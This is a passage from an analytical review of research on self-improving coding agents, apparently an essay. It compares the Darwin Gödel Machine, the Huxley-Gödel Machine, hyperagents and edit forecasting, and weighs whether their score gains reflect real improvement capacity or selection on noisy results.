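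Self-editing did make attempts more likely to produce a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of the full system's attempts succeeded, compared with 33% for the fixed editor. The self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the overall rates were 75% and 23%. The fixed editor, which was the initial agent, apparently became worse at editing its descendants as their code changed, while the descendants could still edit themselves. Producing working agents reliably is part of the capacity to improve, but the possible gain is limited, because an editor that starts with a success rate of 43% can at most produce 2.3 times as many working agents per attempt.

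The edits seem to have been close to guesswork. If reading about a failed task helped an agent fix it, the child should have repaired that task more often than the parent's other failures. Among the 145 edits that allowed this comparison, 12 repaired the task the agent had read about, while chance would have given about 16. The test would probably have detected a useful effect, since it had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six others.

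A system can still improve a lot through edits that don't help on average, if it keeps the ones that happen to turn out well. Rong He simulated each run 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulations used the real runs' success rates and noise, and a spread of edit effects estimated from those runs' logs.

| Version, on SWE-bench Verified | Average measured effect of an edit | Best score reached | Median best score in simulations |
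|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% |
| Fixed editor | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% |

The simulated full system finished 7 points ahead of the simulated fixed editor, mostly because it produced more working agents to choose from. A rising score is therefore no evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves. The simulations don't prove that the real system improved by selection alone, because they used settings taken from the runs they were meant to explain.

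The table also casts doubt on the no-archive comparison. The version without an archive keeps every working child, even one that scores worse than its parent, so it lacks selection too. Its poor result is close to what edits with no effect would produce. A meliorizer would have kept the parent whenever the child scored worse. The comparison doesn't include one, so it can't show whether an archive beats meliorizing.

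A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the meliorizing rule. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered reasoning questions by following a set of written instructions. In each of eight steps, the model revised the instructions after being shown one failure, and the system kept the revision if the score on a separate set of questions didn't drop. One starting version contained a planted error, a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Over eight runs from that version, scores on questions not used in the process rose by an average of 14.5 points, because the model removed the rule. When the starting instructions had no planted error, the average gain was 0.4 points. The model that wrote the revisions never changed, so no swap could have made it worse at finding improvements, but the process still found no further gains within eight steps.

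This contrary evidence also has weaknesses. It comes from a single-author preprint, the DGM tested each agent only once, and the logs cover only one pair of models from 2024. The better agents may also have had less room to improve, which would hide an increase in their editing skill.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's score predicts how well its descendants will do. They call an agent's capacity for improvement "metaproductivity". After a run had finished, they found the highest score among each agent's descendants and correlated it with the agent's own score. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

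They did this for the DGM and for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always extends the agent with the best score so far. The correlations were positive but weak. SICA is the closest of these systems to a meliorizer, although it also keeps a record of earlier agents.

Their alternative is to judge an agent by its "clade", a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate pools every test that anyone in the clade has taken:

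estimate(a) = passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade).

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tests, and its three children passed 6 of 30 in total. Agent B passed 24 of 60, and its two children passed 36 of 60 in total. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 36/90, or 40%, for A and 60/120, or 50%, for B. The system would extend A if it compared only the agents' own scores, but it would extend B if it used the pooled estimates.

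To test the estimate fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, then used the agent's other branches to predict that descendant's result. The table gives correlations weighted by the number of tests used for each prediction, with unweighted correlations in brackets.

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
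|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Own score, DGM | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Results of other descendants | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

A correlation of 0.44 means that scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in how well the best descendants do. That is fairly strong evidence against treating the present score as a stand-in for improvement capacity. But the comparison has some problems:

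- SICA and the DGM use the same predictor, an agent's own score, and still get different correlations. The figures must come from different trees, so the predictors weren't competing on the same agents.
- Some scores come from few tests. An agent that can solve half of all tasks has a standard deviation of about 16 points on a random ten. Such noise would weaken the correlation even if true ability predicted improvement well.
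- The target is the highest score among the descendants, which tends to rise with their number. Each system gave more descendants to the agents that its own rule favoured, and this could help that rule look accurate.

On SWE-bench, the unweighted figures also put the descendants' results only slightly ahead of the agent's own score.

### Results against the rivals

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses the clade estimate to choose which agent to extend. For each agent, it draws a plausible success rate at random from a range that narrows as tests accumulate, then extends the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, sometimes selects agents with few tests even when their estimates aren't the highest. The HGM chooses separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one, so a child that fails its first few tests needn't be tested further. It creates a new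 agent only while the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, so after 800 tests it has about 55 agents.

All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini took the tests. On Polyglot, two versions of the open model Qwen3-Coder did these jobs.

| System | SWE-bench, from 40% | Processor hours | Polyglot, from 20.3% | Processor hours |
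|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM came first on both benchmarks, but only by a few tasks. Its final agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the other two systems' agents solved 32 and 30. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 360 of its 800 tests. Wang and colleagues report one score for each system, with no error intervals, so another run could easily change the order. The HGM's saving in processor time is larger, but some of it comes from running many steps in parallel rather than from judging agents by their descendants.

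A longer run gives better evidence that the improvements are real. Using 8,000 tests across all 500 problems, the HGM raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent solved 40.1% of the problems from the related SWE-bench Lite that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the original agent.

### In what sense the HGM approximates a Gödel machine

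A Gödel machine swaps only after proving that swapping beats waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the true expected quality of the best final agent in any clade. Their theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, so the machine loses no reward while it searches.
- The machine can repeat its tests under identical conditions, and it knows the utility function completely.
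- Proofs use up none of its budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

The oracle then supplies both sides of the target theorem, because swapping has the same value as extending the child, and waiting has the same value as extending the parent. The proof is short because the machine needs only these two values when everything else uses no resources.

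These assumptions remove most of what makes the original decision hard, and the oracle removes the need to forecast ideas that nobody has had.

The HGM has no oracle, so it estimates an agent's value from the average result of its existing descendants. The theorem doesn't limit the error of this clade estimate. The true value also depends on the remaining budget, which the estimate ignores. The HGM adjusts to a shrinking budget only by choosing less randomly, so that it picks the agent with the highest estimate more often.

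### Making the searcher editable

Even in the full DGM, part of the searcher stays fixed. The agent edits its own code, but a procedure written by the designers turns failures into instructions for the edits. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The task agent corresponds to the acting policy and the meta agent to the searcher. The rules for choosing parents and testing children remain fixed in the main experiments.

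The study ran each method five times and reports medians. On Polyglot, with the same model settings as the DGM, the hyperagents' score on the training tasks rose from 14% to 34%, compared with 38% for the DGM. Making the searcher editable therefore gave no visible advantage on coding problems. This isn't surprising, because skill at a task is most likely to carry over to self-editing when the task is also coding.

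The advantage appeared on two other kinds of task, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds on both, hyperagents scored 0.71 in paper review and 0.37 in robotics when tested on problems they hadn't trained on. With the meta agent frozen in its initial form, the scores were 0.00 and 0.21. But a DGM whose fixed procedure the researchers had rewritten by hand for these tasks scored 0.59 and 0.35, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents.

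In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from the earlier runs a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and tested which part of the hyperagents was responsible for later gains. They held the meta agent fixed, let it make 50 attempts at improving the task agent, and measured the rise in score.

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
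|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The hyperagents in the first and last rows both began with a median score of 0 on the new job, but one gained nothing and the other gained 0.63. A meliorizer comparing their starting scores would have rated them equal. The transferred meta agents had features that help with any long series of edits, such as a record of which changes had raised the score and a memory of earlier diagnoses.

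The starting score of 0 makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The initial agent scored 0 because it didn't produce its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't grade mathematics. Much of the early gain may have come from fixing the format. The advantage also didn't clearly last. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and a new one reached 0.61, a difference well within the noise. A better searcher seems to have saved time here without leading to a much better program, so it would be most useful to an agent with few attempts left.

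The researchers transferred the hyperagents whose descendants had improved on them the most, giving less credit for gains that came many generations later. Unlike the HGM's estimate, this criterion measures improvement rather than the level reached, so a good starting score doesn't count in an agent's favour.

### Testing the searcher separately

In an ordinary run, the searcher and the program it works on change together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a gain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two programs that both score 0. Any searcher, good or bad, will gain 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. If an early searcher works on the first program and a later one on the second, the later searcher appears to be far better, though there is no difference between the two searchers. A searcher may also improve while its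 gains shrink, because the program has less room for improvement. Rong He's finding that better agents don't make better edits is open to this objection.

The remedy is to give an earlier and a later searcher the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and found that 26 claim a better improving procedure. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 use the same starting program and a matched budget. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluate two or more complete runs on tests outside the development process. An AI assistant proposed most of the classifications in this review and made a fair number of errors, but a person independently classified all the comparisons between searchers.

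Three of the four proper comparisons favoured the later searcher, and the fourth had mixed results. In one, a system called MetaRSI made two copies of the same program. Its original searcher improved one copy by 4.9 points, and its updated searcher improved the other by 7.2. So a system can apparently improve its own searcher, though few researchers have tested this.

Chen and colleagues don't count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* as a proper comparison, because it moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version of the paper also includes a test that moved only the meta agent (shown in the table above), which answers that objection.

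They also work out what happens when a meliorizer swaps on noisy scores, a version of the optimizer's curse. Suppose it tests 99 candidates, and none is better than its first program. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, it will still make 4.2 swaps on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, its recorded score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. Rong He puts the error in one of the DGM's SWE-bench evaluations at about 2.3 points, so luck alone would add nearly 6 points. The DGM's rise of 30 points is much too large to be luck alone, but the HGM's leads of 3 points over the DGM and 7 over SICA could be, assuming that the error was about as large with the newer models.

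For an agent that can't return to an old program, each of those four swaps would bring in new code that could damage its searcher, with no benefit in return.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

An agent can also try to predict what a change will do before testing it. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecasting program to the hyperagents. The program reads the proposed edit, the parent's results and the history of earlier edits, then estimates the probability that the child will solve each task. If the predicted total is below the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit using the forecast. The system then tests the child regardless of the second forecast.

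The meta agent also periodically rewrites the forecaster based on its past errors. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better on edits made after the rewrite. This is a meliorizing rule with a safeguard, because the meta agent can't fit the new version to edits that don't exist yet. New versions made smaller errors in 19 of 28 such comparisons. If both versions were equally likely to win each comparison, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence that the forecasts improve is modest.

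The forecasts made the search more efficient. In five runs of 40 generations on Polyglot, the best score so far, averaged over each run, had a median of 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. Forecasting uses extra computation, and the advantage shrank from 46% to about 11% when both searches used the same amount of computation. On 166 coding problems that the search hadn't used, the chosen agents beat the initial agent by 13.3 percentage points with forecasts and 5.4 without.

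This partly answers the worry that an agent can't predict a successor without running it. But the forecaster predicts only the child's own performance. In the sorting robot's case, it could predict that a candidate would sort 110 parts an hour, but it would miss that the searcher had been deleted. Xie and colleagues forecast something close to a candidate's frozen value, while the decision to swap also requires a forecast of its improvement capacity.

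### The archive keeps the parent

The DGM, the HGM and the hyperagents all keep the old agent when they create a new one. If a child scores well but has lost the ability to edit code, it will produce no working children. The system can then go back to the child's parent or to any other agent in the archive, so the mistake wastes only some tests.

These systems therefore choose which branch to extend next, which is more like Pandora choosing a box than an agent choosing a successor. The program that manages the archive is also a searcher, and no swap can change it, because in the main experiments the agents can't rewrite the rules for choosing parents or running tests. This design makes the experiments safer and easier to interpret, but it also removes the danger in the asteroid example. Even the DGM without an archive has only part of that danger, because it replaces an agent only with a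 child that works.

The measurements still give a rough idea of how much an agent might lose by making an irreversible choice based on scores. Suppose it must commit to one of ten candidates, and both their scores and the best results they would lead to follow bell curves. With perfect foresight, it could expect a result 1.5 standard deviations above the average candidate's. If it chooses by a score whose correlation with the later result is 0.29, as in the DGM's tree on SWE-bench, it can expect only 0.4. With the HGM's correlation of 0.78, it could expect 1.2.

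But the agent couldn't use the HGM's method for this choice, because a new candidate has no descendants and its clade estimate is just its own score. To learn more, the agent would have to keep its present program while each candidate produced and tested several generations of successors, which requires time and a safe place to run them.
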